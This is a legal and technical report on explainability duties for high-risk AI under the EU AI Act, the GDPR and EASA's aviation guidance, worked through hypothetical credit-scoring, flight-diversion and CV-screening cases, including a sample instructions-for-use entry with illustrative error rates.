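# Explainability requirements for high-risk AI under the EU AI Act and European aviation rules

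## Who needs an explanation, and what the word means

Explainability is the capability of an artificial intelligence (AI) system to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information on how it produces its results. An explanation is one piece of that information. Several sets of European rules call for explainability. The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), or AI Act, is a binding regulation that covers most sectors of the economy. Its strictest rules for permitted AI apply to "high-risk AI systems", which are safety components of certain regulated products and systems with a listed use, such as judging whether a person is creditworthy. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives further rights to people who face automated decisions. In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft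 and drafts the EU's aviation safety rules, has published guidance and proposed rules on AI, neither of which is binding yet.

### A refused loan and a diverted flight

In one hypothetical case, a bank uses a neural network to predict the risk that loan applicants will default. A customer asks for €15,000, the network predicts a high risk, an employee reviews the file, and the bank refuses the loan. In another, an airliner is two hours from its destination when storms approach the airport. An AI-based system in the cockpit compares weather, fuel and runways at several airports and recommends diverting to one of them, and the crew accepts.

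A customer who asks "why?" wants to know which facts counted against them, whether those facts are right, and whether there are grounds to object. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, says in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that people who cannot see why a decision went against them cannot challenge it when it is unfair, discriminatory or mistaken. Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium) tells companies in its *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025) that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court.

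The bank's reviewer is looking at the same file but has a different problem. They have a few minutes to review the score and can disagree with it. They need to know whether the score is based on something they can check, such as a missed payment that the customer has since disputed, and whether this customer resembles the people whose records the system learned from.

The pilot has less time than either of them and other work to do. A useful answer might be that the crosswind at the original airport will exceed the aircraft's limit before arrival, and that the nearer alternative has a closed runway. The pilot can check both against other sources.

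Months or years before this flight, a certifier asks why anyone should expect the system to make sound recommendations across the whole range of conditions for which the manufacturer wants approval. If the diversion ends badly, an accident investigator asks what the system computed that evening, from which inputs, and whether its output contributed to the accident.

EASA's *Concept Paper*, the agency's main guidance on machine learning, starts from the principle that the explanation a system must supply depends on its audience, because details of a model's inner workings may help a developer but mean nothing to a pilot. The same idea appears outside aviation. PANELFIT, an EU-funded research project, asks for explanations that are timely and suited to the expertise of the layperson, regulator or researcher who receives them, in its guidance on the Commission expert group's principles for trustworthy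 AI.

### Why a neural network has no rule to quote

Some systems are easy to explain. Suppose the bank used a simple scorecard. It gave each applicant 600 points, subtracted 40 for each missed payment, added 10 for each year in their current job, and refused anyone below 580. The reviewer could read out the rule, and the customer could check the sum.

A deep neural network also does arithmetic, but nobody wrote its rule. It consists of layers of small units. In a common design, each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes on the total, or zero if the total is negative. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights and constants so that the final output comes closer to what happened with past loans. A modest network with 30 inputs, three layers of 200 units and one output has 86,801 adjustable numbers. None of them stands for "missed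 payments", because every input feeds every unit in the first layer, and the later layers mix the results again.

For any one customer, some of the 600 units are active and the others output zero. With that pattern fixed, the whole network reduces to a weighted sum of the 30 inputs, much like the scorecard. But a change in income or age can switch some units on or off, which changes the weighted sum. There are at most 2^600 possible patterns, roughly a 4 followed by 180 zeros. Far fewer occur in practice, but still too many to read. So there may be a compact formula for customers very similar to this one, but there is none for the model as a whole. Even the compact formula describes only the arithmetic and doesn't show that the bank is right to lend on that basis.

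This matters to certifiers because their assessment of ordinary aircraft software relies on engineers breaking a requirement for the whole system into smaller ones, until each piece of code can be traced to one of them. In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) notes that the behaviour of a system that learns from data may be hard to describe fully in this way. The agency's partial substitute is "learning assurance", its term for planned actions which show that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. EASA also concedes in the *Concept Paper* that developers may not always be able to open the "black box" far enough and may have to deal with the remaining risk by other means.

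The EU legislators had the same difficulty in mind. *Recital 72* of the Act, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, links the transparency requirement for high-risk systems to concerns about the "opacity and complexity" of some of them. A recital is a passage in a law's preamble that gives the reasons for its rules but does not itself create duties.

### Kinds of explanation

A local explanation accounts for one output, such as this customer's risk score. A global explanation accounts for the model's behaviour as a whole, such as how predicted risk tends to vary with income across all customers. One does not follow from the other, since higher income may lower the predicted risk for most people but make no difference for a customer whose file activates a different pattern of units. The customer and the pilot mostly need local explanations, while the certifier mostly needs global ones.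 The investigator may need both, because a single bad output could be a one-off or a sign of a wider fault.

A post hoc explanation comes from a separate method that someone runs after training on a model that people can't read directly. It can be local or global. The scorecard needs none, because the rule that produces the score also explains it. A post hoc explanation of a neural network is a separate calculation, so it can differ from what the network actually computes. How closely the two match is called faithfulness, and a developer has to test for it.

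Three related words cause trouble, because engineers, lawyers and regulators use them differently:

- **Transparency** is the broadest. The legislators describe it in *Recital 27*, also reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, which restates non-binding ethics guidelines from 2019. It includes traceability and explainability, but also telling people that they are dealing with an AI system, telling deployers what the system can and cannot do, and telling affected persons about their rights. A bank could do several of these things without explaining a single score.
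- **Interpretability**, among engineers, usually means that a person can read the model directly, as with the scorecard. The AI Act uses the verb "interpret" for something else. Under *Article 13* in the European Commission's consolidated text, providers must make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the *output* and use it appropriately. A deployer might manage that without being able to read the model.
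- **Explainability** is the capability defined at the start. It covers readable models and also opaque ones that come with a good enough post hoc method.

The AI Act defines none of the three. They are not among the 68 original definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, and the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, did not add them. It reworded the definition of "safety component" and added two categories of smaller company. A bank therefore cannot look up what counts as an explanation. It has to work that out from each article by asking what the recipient is meant to be able to do with the information.

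Some scholars think the emphasis on explanation is a mistake. *Reclaiming transparency* (Busuioc et al., 2023), a critique of the draft Act, argues that providers shape their own explanations and nobody outside checks whether they are accurate, so substituting them for transparency leaves it open to manipulation. The final Act partly meets this objection by requiring providers to draw up technical documentation from which authorities can assess whether a system complies. But the objection still partly applies, because providers write that documentation too.

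### The people and organisations involved

Under the AI Act, a provider is an organisation that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. A bank that buys a scoring product is a deployer, and a bank that builds its own is both. The distinction matters for explanations because the provider usually knows how the model works, but the deployer deals with the customer.

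The deployer must assign people to supervise a high-risk system. The Act has no single noun for such a person, so this report uses "overseer". Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that an overseer, such as the bank's reviewer, can interpret its output correctly and disregard or reverse it.

The customer is an affected person, someone subject to a decision that a deployer bases on an AI system's output. *Article 86* in the European Commission's consolidated text gives such people a right to obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if, among other conditions, the system has a use listed in Annex III to the Act, such as credit scoring, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects.

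Two kinds of body check compliance. A notified body is an independent organisation, designated by a national authority, that assesses certain systems before they reach the market. Among the Annex III uses, only biometric systems currently involve one, so the bank's scoring system would not. A market surveillance authority is the national authority that enforces the rules on systems already on the market. In a doctoral thesis at Lund University on transparency in EU law, Söderlund puts more weight on what such oversight bodies can see than on what individuals receive. One practical reason for that view is that an authority can compare thousands of refusals, while a customer sees only one.

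In aviation, EASA and the national aviation authorities approve products and systems. The applicant is the organisation that asks for approval, typically a manufacturer, rather than a person applying for a loan. The end user is the person who works with the system in operations, such as a pilot, an air traffic controller or a maintenance engineer. The AI Act affects these people and organisations mostly indirectly, because the Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it adopts aviation safety rules.

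### EASA's definition and its four groups

EASA's *Concept Paper* defines AI explainability as the capability to give people, at the right time, "understandable, reliable, and relevant information with the appropriate level of detail" on how an application arrives at its results. EASA warns that the definition may change as research advances. It also distinguishes explainability, the capability, from an explanation, the information itself.

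Almost every adjective in the definition depends on the reader. What is relevant to an investigator may be clutter to a pilot. The *Concept Paper* accordingly sorts the people who need explanations into four groups:

- those who develop AI applications, such as software engineers and data scientists;
- those who approve or certify systems that contain them, such as EASA and national authorities;
- those who work with them in operations, such as flight crew and air traffic controllers;
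- those who analyse afterwards what an application did, such as maintenance staff and safety investigators.

A maintenance engineer can belong to more than one group. An engineer who uses an AI tool to look for cracks in X-ray images is an end user of that tool. The same engineer does after-the-fact analysis when asked to find out why a cockpit system behaved oddly on its last flight.

EASA sorts the four groups' motivations into two lists. Developers, certifiers and analysts share one because they all want a very detailed view of how the system works internally. They want to make the system trustworthy, establish causal relationships between the model's inputs and outputs, and find the model's boundaries so that someone can fix it. They also want to expose undesirable bias in the data or the model, and to identify and explain errors or regions of input where performance is poor. The list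 also includes certification and oversight, continuous analysis of the system's behaviour, and the investigation of accidents and incidents. EASA calls this development and post-operations explainability.

The list for end users, which covers operational explainability, is much shorter. Explanations should help build their trust and let them anticipate what the AI will do and understand its actions and decisions. Trust needs the most care of these aims, because a persuasive explanation of a wrong recommendation also builds trust. EASA observes that operators may trust a system's outputs too much or too little. A better aim would be for pilots to rely on the system when it is right and notice when it is wrong.

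The *Concept Paper* dates from March 2024 and is not binding. EASA (2026) released a successor, Proposed Issue 03, for comment until 12 August 2026. According to an unsigned blog summary, mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), the draft keeps the division between operational and development explainability. EASA has also responded to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems by proposing detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. If EASA adopts these specifications, they would carry more legal weight than the guidance.

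### Audiences, questions and texts

The table lists the audiences together, and its times are rough estimates for cases like the two above. Article 86 sets no deadline, and the *Concept Paper* calls only for appropriate timing. "Binding" refers to the status of the text, although the high-risk requirements in Articles 11, 13 and 14 do not start to apply to credit scoring until 2 December 2027.

| Audience | What "why?" means to them | Time they have | Text that serves them |
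|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer (the bank) | What can this system do, where does it fail, and how should our staff read its output? | Weeks, before use begins | AI Act, Article 13 (binding) |
| Overseer (the bank's reviewer) | Should I rely on this score or override it? | Minutes | AI Act, Article 14 (binding) |
| Affected person (the customer) | What counted against me, and can I contest it? | Days or weeks | AI Act, Article 86, and the GDPR (binding) |
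| Market surveillance authority or notified body | Does the system meet the legal requirements? | Weeks or months | AI Act, Article 11, on technical documentation (binding) |
| End user (the pilot) | Why this airport, and does it fit what I can see? | Seconds to minutes | *Concept Paper*, operational explainability (guidance); NPA 2025-07 (proposed) |
| Developer | Where does the model go wrong, and how do we fix it? | Months | *Concept Paper*, development and post-operations explainability (guidance); NPA 2025-07 (proposed) |
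| Certifier | Will it behave acceptably in all the conditions we approve? | Months or years | The same texts as for the developer |
| Accident investigator | What did it compute, from which inputs, and did that contribute? | Months | *Concept Paper*, development and post-operations explainability (guidance) |

The table has no row for the passengers on the diverted flight. Annex III does not list flight operations, so Article 86 does not require the airline to explain to them what part the AI system played.

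## Working out which rules apply and from when

The AI Act sorts systems by the product they belong to and by how they are used, so the bank's credit model and the airliner's diversion system come under very different rules. An organisation can work out its position in four steps, by asking whether its system is high-risk, which part of the Act's Annex I covers the product (if any), whether the organisation is the provider or the deployer, and when the duties start. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, amended rules that affect all four steps. It has been in force since 27 July 2026.

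The steps assume that the Act covers the system. Under the basic definition in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, an AI system infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions or recommendations. A scorecard probably falls outside this definition if a bank employee wrote every rule by hand. A company based outside the EU comes under the Act if it markets its system in the EU or if someone uses the output there. The Act exempts systems that serve only military purposes or scientific research.

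### Two routes to high-risk status

Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by one of the laws in Annex I, and that law requires a third party to assess the product before it reaches the market.

Legislators rewrote the definition of "safety component" in the 2026 regulation because they thought the old one covered too many systems. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. A new paragraph 1a in Article 6 excludes systems that serve only non-safety aspects of things like convenience, user assistance or performance optimisation. Paragraph 1b reverses this exclusion if the system's failure would endanger health and safety. Software that adjusts cabin lighting for comfort is therefore excluded. Software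 that reduces an aircraft's fuel load to save money is a safety component if a fault could leave the aircraft short of fuel, even if its purpose is to optimise performance.

Article 6(2) makes the systems listed in Annex III high-risk because of their use, whether or not they belong to a product. The annex covers eight areas, including biometrics, education, employment, access to essential services, and law enforcement. Article 6(3) exempts systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they only convert documents into a standard format or prepare material for a human assessment. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning that it evaluates personal aspects of them by automated processing of their data. Software that ranks job applicants or scores borrowers normally profiles people.

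A provider that relies on Article 6(3) must document its reasoning before marketing the system, and authorities can ask to see it. The European Union's 2026 regulation shortened the required entry in the EU database but kept the duty to register.

### Section A or Section B

For systems on the product route, the next step is to find the product's law in Annex I. Section A lists laws on products such as medical devices, toys and lifts. The AI Act's requirements apply directly to systems covered by these laws, and the provider shows compliance as part of the product's usual assessment. A new Article 2(13) requires the Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, where those requirements can be limited because the product law already protects people at least as well. The requirements it could limit include Article 13 on information for deployers and Article 14 on human oversight.

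Section B lists laws on products with their own long-standing approval systems, including cars, trains, marine equipment and aircraft. The 2026 regulation moved machinery there. Under the amended Article 2(2), only Article 6(1), Article 60a and Articles 102 to 112 apply to high-risk systems related to these products. Three articles on regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised test environments, also apply once the sector's own law has incorporated the AI Act's requirements. None of these provisions entitles anyone to an explanation. The new Article 60a lets member states allow real-world tests of whether a Section B system would meet Articles 8 to 15, under a testing plan agreed with the authority.

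### Who is the provider and who is the deployer

An organisation that buys an AI system is usually a deployer. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, however, it becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk.

The original provider must then help the new one. Under the 2026 regulation, this help includes enough technical documentation to assess compliance, information about known limitations and failure modes, and technical access for testing. This matters for explanations because the new provider may otherwise be unable to find out how the model works. The duty does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one.

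### What "taken into account" means for aviation

Section B includes Regulation (EU) 2018/1139, the EU's basic law on civil aviation. The AI Act affects aviation mainly through Article 108, which inserted a sentence into that law's provisions on airworthiness, air traffic management and drones. Under that sentence, when the Commission adopts detailed rules under those provisions on AI systems that are safety components, the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act "shall be taken into account". The 2026 regulation inserted the same sentence into seven more articles of the aviation law (27, 31, 32, 36, 39, 50 and 53), which concern aircrew training, air operations, aerodromes and air traffic controllers.

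Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act (Articles 8 to 15) covers risk management, data, technical documentation, record-keeping, information for deployers, human oversight, and accuracy and robustness. The Commission must take these requirements into account when it writes aviation rules on AI. A fair reading is that it must consider each one and be able to justify leaving it out or changing it.

The phrase does not require the Commission to copy the articles, and it sets no deadline. Any obligations on manufacturers or airlines would have to come from an aviation rule. Recital 44 of the European Union's 2026 regulation says that the Commission should respect the technical and regulatory features of aviation and not interfere with the sector's existing approval and enforcement arrangements.

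The same regulation is stricter about machinery. The Commission must adopt health and safety requirements for machinery which ensure that the relevant parts of Section 2 "are reflected". It must also keep protection consistent with the AI Act and have the new rules apply by 2 August 2028. The regulation sets no equivalent obligation for aviation. According to Recital 27, all Section B laws will "in due course" incorporate requirements corresponding to Articles 8 to 15, but this prediction does not bind the Commission.

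Article 86, which gives affected people a right to an explanation, is in Chapter IX, not Section 2, so the passengers on the diverted flight would not gain that right even if the Commission copied all of Section 2 into aviation law.

The Annex I entry for aviation covers the aviation regulation only for the design, production and marketing of certain aircraft, "where it concerns unmanned aircraft" and their parts. Read literally, that includes drones but excludes airliners and control-room software, which would then not be high-risk under Article 6(1). This makes little difference for explainability, because Article 108 refers to safety components rather than high-risk systems and so covers all of them. A literal reading could still matter for general duties elsewhere in the Act, such as supporting staff's AI literacy under Article 4, because Article 2(2) exempts only high-risk systems from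 those duties.

### The dates

The legislators postponed the high-risk rules by 16 months for Annex III systems and 12 months for Annex I systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Harmonised standards are particularly important because a provider that follows one is presumed to comply with the law.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Chapters I and II: scope, definitions, AI literacy and most of the banned practices |
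| 27 July 2026 | Articles 102 to 110, including Article 108 on aviation, and the seven additions to the aviation regulation |
| 2 August 2026 | Provisions without a date of their own, including most of Chapter IX |
| 2 December 2027 | Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3, for Annex III systems |
| 2 August 2028 | Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3, for Annex I systems |
| 2 August 2030 | Final date for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

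Under Article 2(2), Sections 2 and 3 do not apply to Section B products even after the 2028 date, so an aircraft manufacturer needs to track the dates in aviation rules instead.

The amended Article 111(2) also exempts operators of high-risk systems from the Act if the systems were on the market or in service before the relevant date, unless the design changes significantly from that date on. Under Recital 39, the date of the first unit determines whether the exemption applies, so a company that lawfully sells one unit before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model afterwards without meeting the new requirements.

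### Does Article 86 apply yet?

Article 86 has no application date of its own, so it applies from the general date of 2 August 2026. But its right to an explanation covers decisions based on high-risk systems listed in Annex III, and Article 6(2), which makes those systems high-risk, does not apply until 2 December 2027. It is therefore unclear whether a customer whom the bank refuses between those dates has a right to an explanation.

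There is a reasonable argument that the Article 86 right to an explanation already applies. Article 113 lists its exceptions down to single paragraphs and does not list Article 86. Recital 40, which gives the reasons for the delay, refers only to obligations in Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III. Those reasons also fit Article 86 poorly, because a bank doesn't need a harmonised standard to tell a customer what counted against them. Anyone can also already see that Annex III lists credit scoring.

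On the other hand, the Act's list of definitions does not include "high-risk AI system". Article 6 determines what the term covers by including the Annex III systems and then excluding some of them under Article 6(3). If Article 86 applied first, a deployer would owe explanations based on a classification that had not yet taken effect. The deployer might also lack the information needed to give them, because the provider's duty to supply information under Article 13 also starts in December 2027.

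Article 111(2) favours the later date. Any credit model that a bank uses before 2 December 2027 is already in service by then, so the concession for older systems covers it. Design changes affect this only if they come on or after that date. The article limits the application of "this Regulation", not just of Chapter III, to "operators", a term that includes deployers in the definitions that Osborne Clarke reproduces. So even if Article 86 has formally applied since August 2026, no private deployer would have to apply it to any system until December 2027.

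The article is binding, and its wording is wider than recital 39, which describes the concession as a way of giving providers time. This weakens any argument from the recital that the concession should not take away a customer's rights. The original Act had no such gap, because Article 86, the Annex III classification and the cut-off for older systems all shared the date of 2 August 2026. The 2026 regulation moved the dates for the classification and the cut-off but not the date for Article 86, which looks more like an oversight than a decision to start the right early. Only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle the question with binding effect.

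The concession also matters after 2027, because a bank that keeps an old model unchanged could argue that it never owes an Article 86 explanation for that model's decisions. That argument would depend largely on what counts as a significant change. Recital 177 of the original Act equates this in substance with a "substantial modification", which the Act defines partly by what the provider planned in its initial conformity assessment. An old model never had such an assessment, so it is hard to say whether routine retraining would end the concession, though giving the model a new purpose probably would.

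None of this delays the customer's rights under the GDPR, which already applies and which the AI Act leaves intact. A bank that waits until December 2027 to work out how to explain its refusals could breach the GDPR in the meantime.

### Where the aviation rules have got to

EASA is preparing aviation's answer to Section 2 in a project called rulemaking task RMT.0742. It issued the terms of reference, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, on 19 June 2024. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026), the agency's work programme, divides the task into four parts:

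1. a detailed specification on AI trustworthiness that responds to Section 2;
2. general "acceptable means of compliance", which are ways of meeting a rule that EASA accepts in advance, with guidance;
3. changes to the rules for the aviation domains that Article 108 identifies;
4. changes to the rules for other domains that need them, such as aerodromes.

The first two parts end with a decision by EASA itself, planned for 2027, which produces technical standards rather than legislation. For the third and fourth parts, EASA sends an opinion to the Commission, which can then adopt binding rules. The planned dates for those rules are 2027 for the Article 108 domains and 2028 for the others. The plan predates the July 2026 amendments, which extended the duty to aerodromes. EASA had scheduled aerodromes for the last part, but they now fall under the same legal duty as airworthiness.

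EASA published NPA 2025-07, the first formal proposal under the task, on 10 November 2025. The proposal sets general specifications for systems that assist people or cooperate with them. According to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*, the group that helped EASA develop it included the US Federal Aviation Administration, Boeing, Thales and Amazon. In the trade press at the time, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 and add this general framework to the rules for each domain.

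The consultation was due to end in February 2026 but closed in March. On 10 September 2026, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that EASA had not published its responses to the comments or issued the second proposal. EASA had planned to consult on that proposal in the first quarter of the year. The plan was more than five months behind by September, and an opinion and a Commission procedure must still follow, so binding domain rules in 2027 look optimistic.

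The June 2026 draft of EASA's *Concept Paper* covers what EASA calls Level 3 AI, or advanced automation, where the human end user may be supervising remotely or absent. The rulemaking task, however, builds on the 2024 edition, which covers systems only up to human-AI cooperation. An applicant with a Level 3 system therefore has draft guidance but no proposed specification.

### Four cases

Suppose a manufacturer wants EASA approval for a landing aid that finds the runway in camera images and shows an airliner's crew whether they are on the correct approach path. A wrong position could lead the aircraft into the ground, so the aid is a safety component. It has no Annex III use and the product falls under aviation law, so the manufacturer does not have to comply directly with Articles 13 and 14, either now or in August 2028. Today the aid needs approval under the existing airworthiness rules,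 which allow EASA to set special conditions for novel features. Designing the aid's explanations around the *Concept Paper* and NPA 2025-07 would be sensible because either could shape those conditions, but neither is binding and the specifications may change before 2027.

The rules apply in much the same way to an air traffic control tool that predicts when two aircraft will come too close and proposes a new heading for one of them. The tool is a safety component under the first limb of the definition because its purpose is to prevent collisions. For transport, Annex III's list of safety components in critical infrastructure mentions only road traffic. Future rules on air traffic management equipment and services will set the AI duties of the tool's supplier and the air navigation service provider that uses it. Any requirements for training controllers to work with the tool would come through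 Articles 50 and 53 of the aviation regulation, two of the seven articles that the legislators amended in 2026.

An airline's CV-screening tool falls under Annex III, which lists systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates. Aviation law doesn't cover the tool, even if the applicants are pilots, because Section B exempts products, not companies. If the airline buys the tool from a software company, that company is the provider and the airline is the deployer. Their duties start on 2 December 2027, subject to the concession for older systems. Rejected applicants could then ask the airline for an explanation under Article 86.

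The airline's position is worse if its recruiters ask a general-purpose chatbot to rank the CVs. This gives the chatbot a high-risk purpose and makes the airline the provider, with duties that include technical documentation and design for human oversight. If the chatbot's developer clearly ruled out high-risk uses, Article 25 does not require the developer to help, and the airline would have to document and explain a model it knows very little about.

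The bank's credit model is also on the Annex III list, which covers systems that evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons. This entry does not cover models that score only companies or that detect financial fraud. Because the bank built the model itself, it is both provider and deployer. If it puts a new model into service in January 2028, all the high-risk duties and Article 86 apply from the first day. If it has used its present model since 2025 and does not change the design, Article 111(2) may exempt it indefinitely from those duties and from Article 86. Two customers with identical files could then have different rights to an explanation under the AI Act, depending on which model scored them.

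## What deployers and human overseers must be told

When an airline buys a CV-screening tool, its recruiters receive a score for each applicant. Article 13 of the AI Act covers what the tool's provider must tell the airline, Article 14 covers what the recruiters who oversee the tool must be able to understand and do, and Article 26 covers the airline's own duties. All three apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027. Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act shows no changes to Articles 13 and 14 in 2026, so commentary on the 2024 wording is still relevant.

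### The general duty in Article 13

Article 13(1) requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that deployers can interpret their output and use it appropriately. Article 13(2) separately requires that the systems come with instructions for use.

Article 13(1) requires an "appropriate type and degree" of transparency, so that the provider and the deployer can meet their obligations in Section 3 of Chapter III. Those obligations include Article 26, so the airline must receive enough information to monitor the tool. Article 86, under which the airline may have to explain a rejection to the applicant, is outside Section 3. The airline could argue that it cannot use a score "appropriately" if it cannot explain the resulting decisions, but the wording does not settle this. It would be safer if the purchase contract required the provider to supply the information needed for such explanations.

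The instructions must be "concise, complete, correct and clear", and deployers must be able to understand them. A document that serves both recruiters and IT staff is hard to keep concise while making it complete. One solution is to write a single page for recruiters and put the rest in annexes.

Providers also need to check their advertising, because the Act defines a system's intended purpose by what the provider specifies in the instructions, technical documentation, and promotional and sales materials. A provider that has tested a tool only on cabin crew could therefore widen the tool's intended purpose by advertising it as a way to find future captains.

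### What the instructions for use must contain

Article 13(3) lists the minimum contents. Some items are compulsory for every high-risk system, and others depend on a condition.

| Item in Article 13(3) | When the provider must include it |
|---|---|
| (a) Identity and contact details of the provider | Always |
| (b)(i) Intended purpose | Always |
| (b)(ii) Tested levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and circumstances that may affect them | Always |
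| (b)(iii) Circumstances of use or foreseeable misuse that may put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk | Always |
| (b)(iv) Technical capabilities to provide information that helps explain the output | "Where applicable" |
| (b)(v) Performance for specific people or groups | "When appropriate" |
| (b)(vi) Specifications for input data, and other relevant information about the training and test data | "When appropriate" |
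| (b)(vii) Information that enables deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately | "Where applicable" |
| (c) Changes that the provider planned at the first conformity assessment | If there are any |
| (d) Human oversight measures, including technical measures that help deployers interpret outputs | Always |
| (e) Computing resources, expected lifetime and maintenance | Always |
| (f) How to collect, store and interpret the system's logs | "Where relevant" |

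Items (b)(iv) and (b)(vii), which deal most directly with explanation, are both conditional. Item (b)(iv) requires a provider to describe an explanation function if the system has one, but does not require the provider to build one. A provider whose system lacks one should still say so, because a buyer may otherwise assume it is included.

The condition in (b)(vii) is harder to understand, because Article 13(1) requires deployers to be able to interpret the output of every high-risk system. A sensible reading is that (b)(vii) applies whenever the output needs interpreting, as a score between 0 and 1 clearly does.

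Item (d) partly fills the gap, because every provider must describe the technical measures "put in place" to help deployers interpret outputs. But a provider could argue that this phrase covers only measures that exist.

A provider of a hiring tool would struggle to justify leaving out performance by group under (b)(v), because discrimination is one of the main risks of such a tool. Even if it could justify the omission, (b)(iii) always requires it to disclose known circumstances that may put fundamental rights at risk, such as the tool underrating older applicants.

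Article 15(3) also requires providers to state accuracy levels in the instructions, along with the metrics used to measure them. The Act sets no minimum accuracy and prescribes no metric, so a provider can choose one that favours its system. Small companies may use a simplified form for their technical documentation under Article 11, but Article 13 allows no simplified form for the instructions.

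### A vague entry and an adequate one

The tool, the instructions and all the figures in this example are invented. The tool scores applications for cabin crew jobs. Its provider tested it on 6,000 old applications, after experienced recruiters had read each CV and judged whether the applicant was qualified. A vague entry might look like this:

> Our AI assesses each CV with 89% accuracy and gives the candidate a match score from 0 to 1. Higher scores mean a better match. A qualified professional should always review the results.

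An adequate entry for the same tool would be longer:

> Use this tool to rank applications for cabin crew jobs. Do not use it for pilots, engineers or office staff, and do not reject anyone until a recruiter has read the CV. The score estimates the probability that experienced recruiters would judge the applicant qualified. In our test, 400 applicants scored between 0.60 and 0.64, and recruiters judged 248 of them (62%) qualified. A score of 0.62 does not mean that the applicant meets 62% of the requirements, ranks above 62% of other applicants or has a 62% chance of doing the job well. The tool recommends applicants who score 0.50 or more. The table shows how often its recommendations were wrong in our test. Some applicants belong to more than one group.

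| Applicants | Qualified, but scored below 0.50 | Unqualified, but scored 0.50 or more |
|---|---|---|
| All | 186 of 2,200 (8%) | 474 of 3,800 (12%) |
| Women | 96 of 1,200 (8%) | 240 of 2,000 (12%) |
| Men | 90 of 1,000 (9%) | 234 of 1,800 (13%) |
| Career break of more than 12 months | 55 of 250 (22%) | 36 of 400 (9%) |
| Main qualification from outside the EU | 38 of 200 (19%) | 50 of 500 (10%) |

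> Do not rely on the score if the applicant has had a career break of more than 12 months or has their main qualification from outside the EU, because the tool tends to score these applicants too low. Do not rely on it for CVs in languages other than English, French or German, because we have not tested any others. The same applies if the screen shows that the tool read less than 90% of the text, which often happens with scanned pages and two-column layouts, or if the score is between 0.45 and 0.55, where a small change in wording can move an applicant across the cut-off. For each applicant, the screen highlights the five passages whose removal would change the score most. These passages affected the score but may have nothing to do with the job.

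The 89% accuracy in the vague entry is correct, since the tool made 660 errors in 6,000 applications. But a tool that rejected every applicant would have been 63% accurate, because 3,800 of them were unqualified.

The problem with career breaks is also hard to see from accuracy alone. The tool was 86% accurate for applicants with a long break, only three percentage points below the overall figure, but it missed 22% of the qualified people in that group, compared with 8% of all qualified applicants. The two accuracy figures are close because the tool wrongly recommended a smaller share of the unqualified applicants with a break. If most of the people with long breaks are women, the airline may also have a problem with indirect sex discrimination, which the rows for women and men do not show.

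The same score can also correspond to different probabilities for different groups of applicants. Suppose 40 of the 400 applicants who scored between 0.60 and 0.64 had taken a long career break, and recruiters judged 30 of those 40 qualified. An applicant with a long break and a score of 0.62 would then have about a 75% probability of being judged qualified. With so few people, the true figure could plausibly be from 60% to 86%, so the provider should not print "75%" without a warning about this uncertainty.

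The airline can use the table to plan its recruiters' work. In the test, 419 applicants with a long break scored below 0.50, and 55 of them were qualified. Recruiters who follow the instructions would therefore read about eight of these CVs for every qualified applicant they find.

### What the overseer must be able to do

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Article 14(4) lists five things that the system must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

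First, overseers must be able to properly understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, including for anomalies and unexpected performance. The Commission's 2021 proposal called for overseers to "fully understand" these capacities, which may have been impossible for a deep neural network. The airline's recruiters need the table of error rates and some way to notice when the tool starts to behave differently. If the average score falls from 0.48 to 0.35 in a week, for example, the cause might be a new CV template that the software reads badly.

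Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The Act emphasises this for systems that inform human decisions, such as the CV tool. A warning in the manual might satisfy the wording, which refers only to awareness. Asking recruiters to record their own opinion before the score appears would be more useful, though a provider would need to test whether this works.

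The third ability is to interpret the output correctly, "taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available". For the CV tool, this means knowing what 0.62 stands for and when to distrust it.

Overseers must be able to decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. For example, a recruiter disregards a score by giving it no weight, and overrides a recommendation by shortlisting someone the tool would leave out. Reversing an output may require undoing its effects. If the tool sends rejection emails overnight, the recruiter needs a way to withdraw them and reopen the applications.

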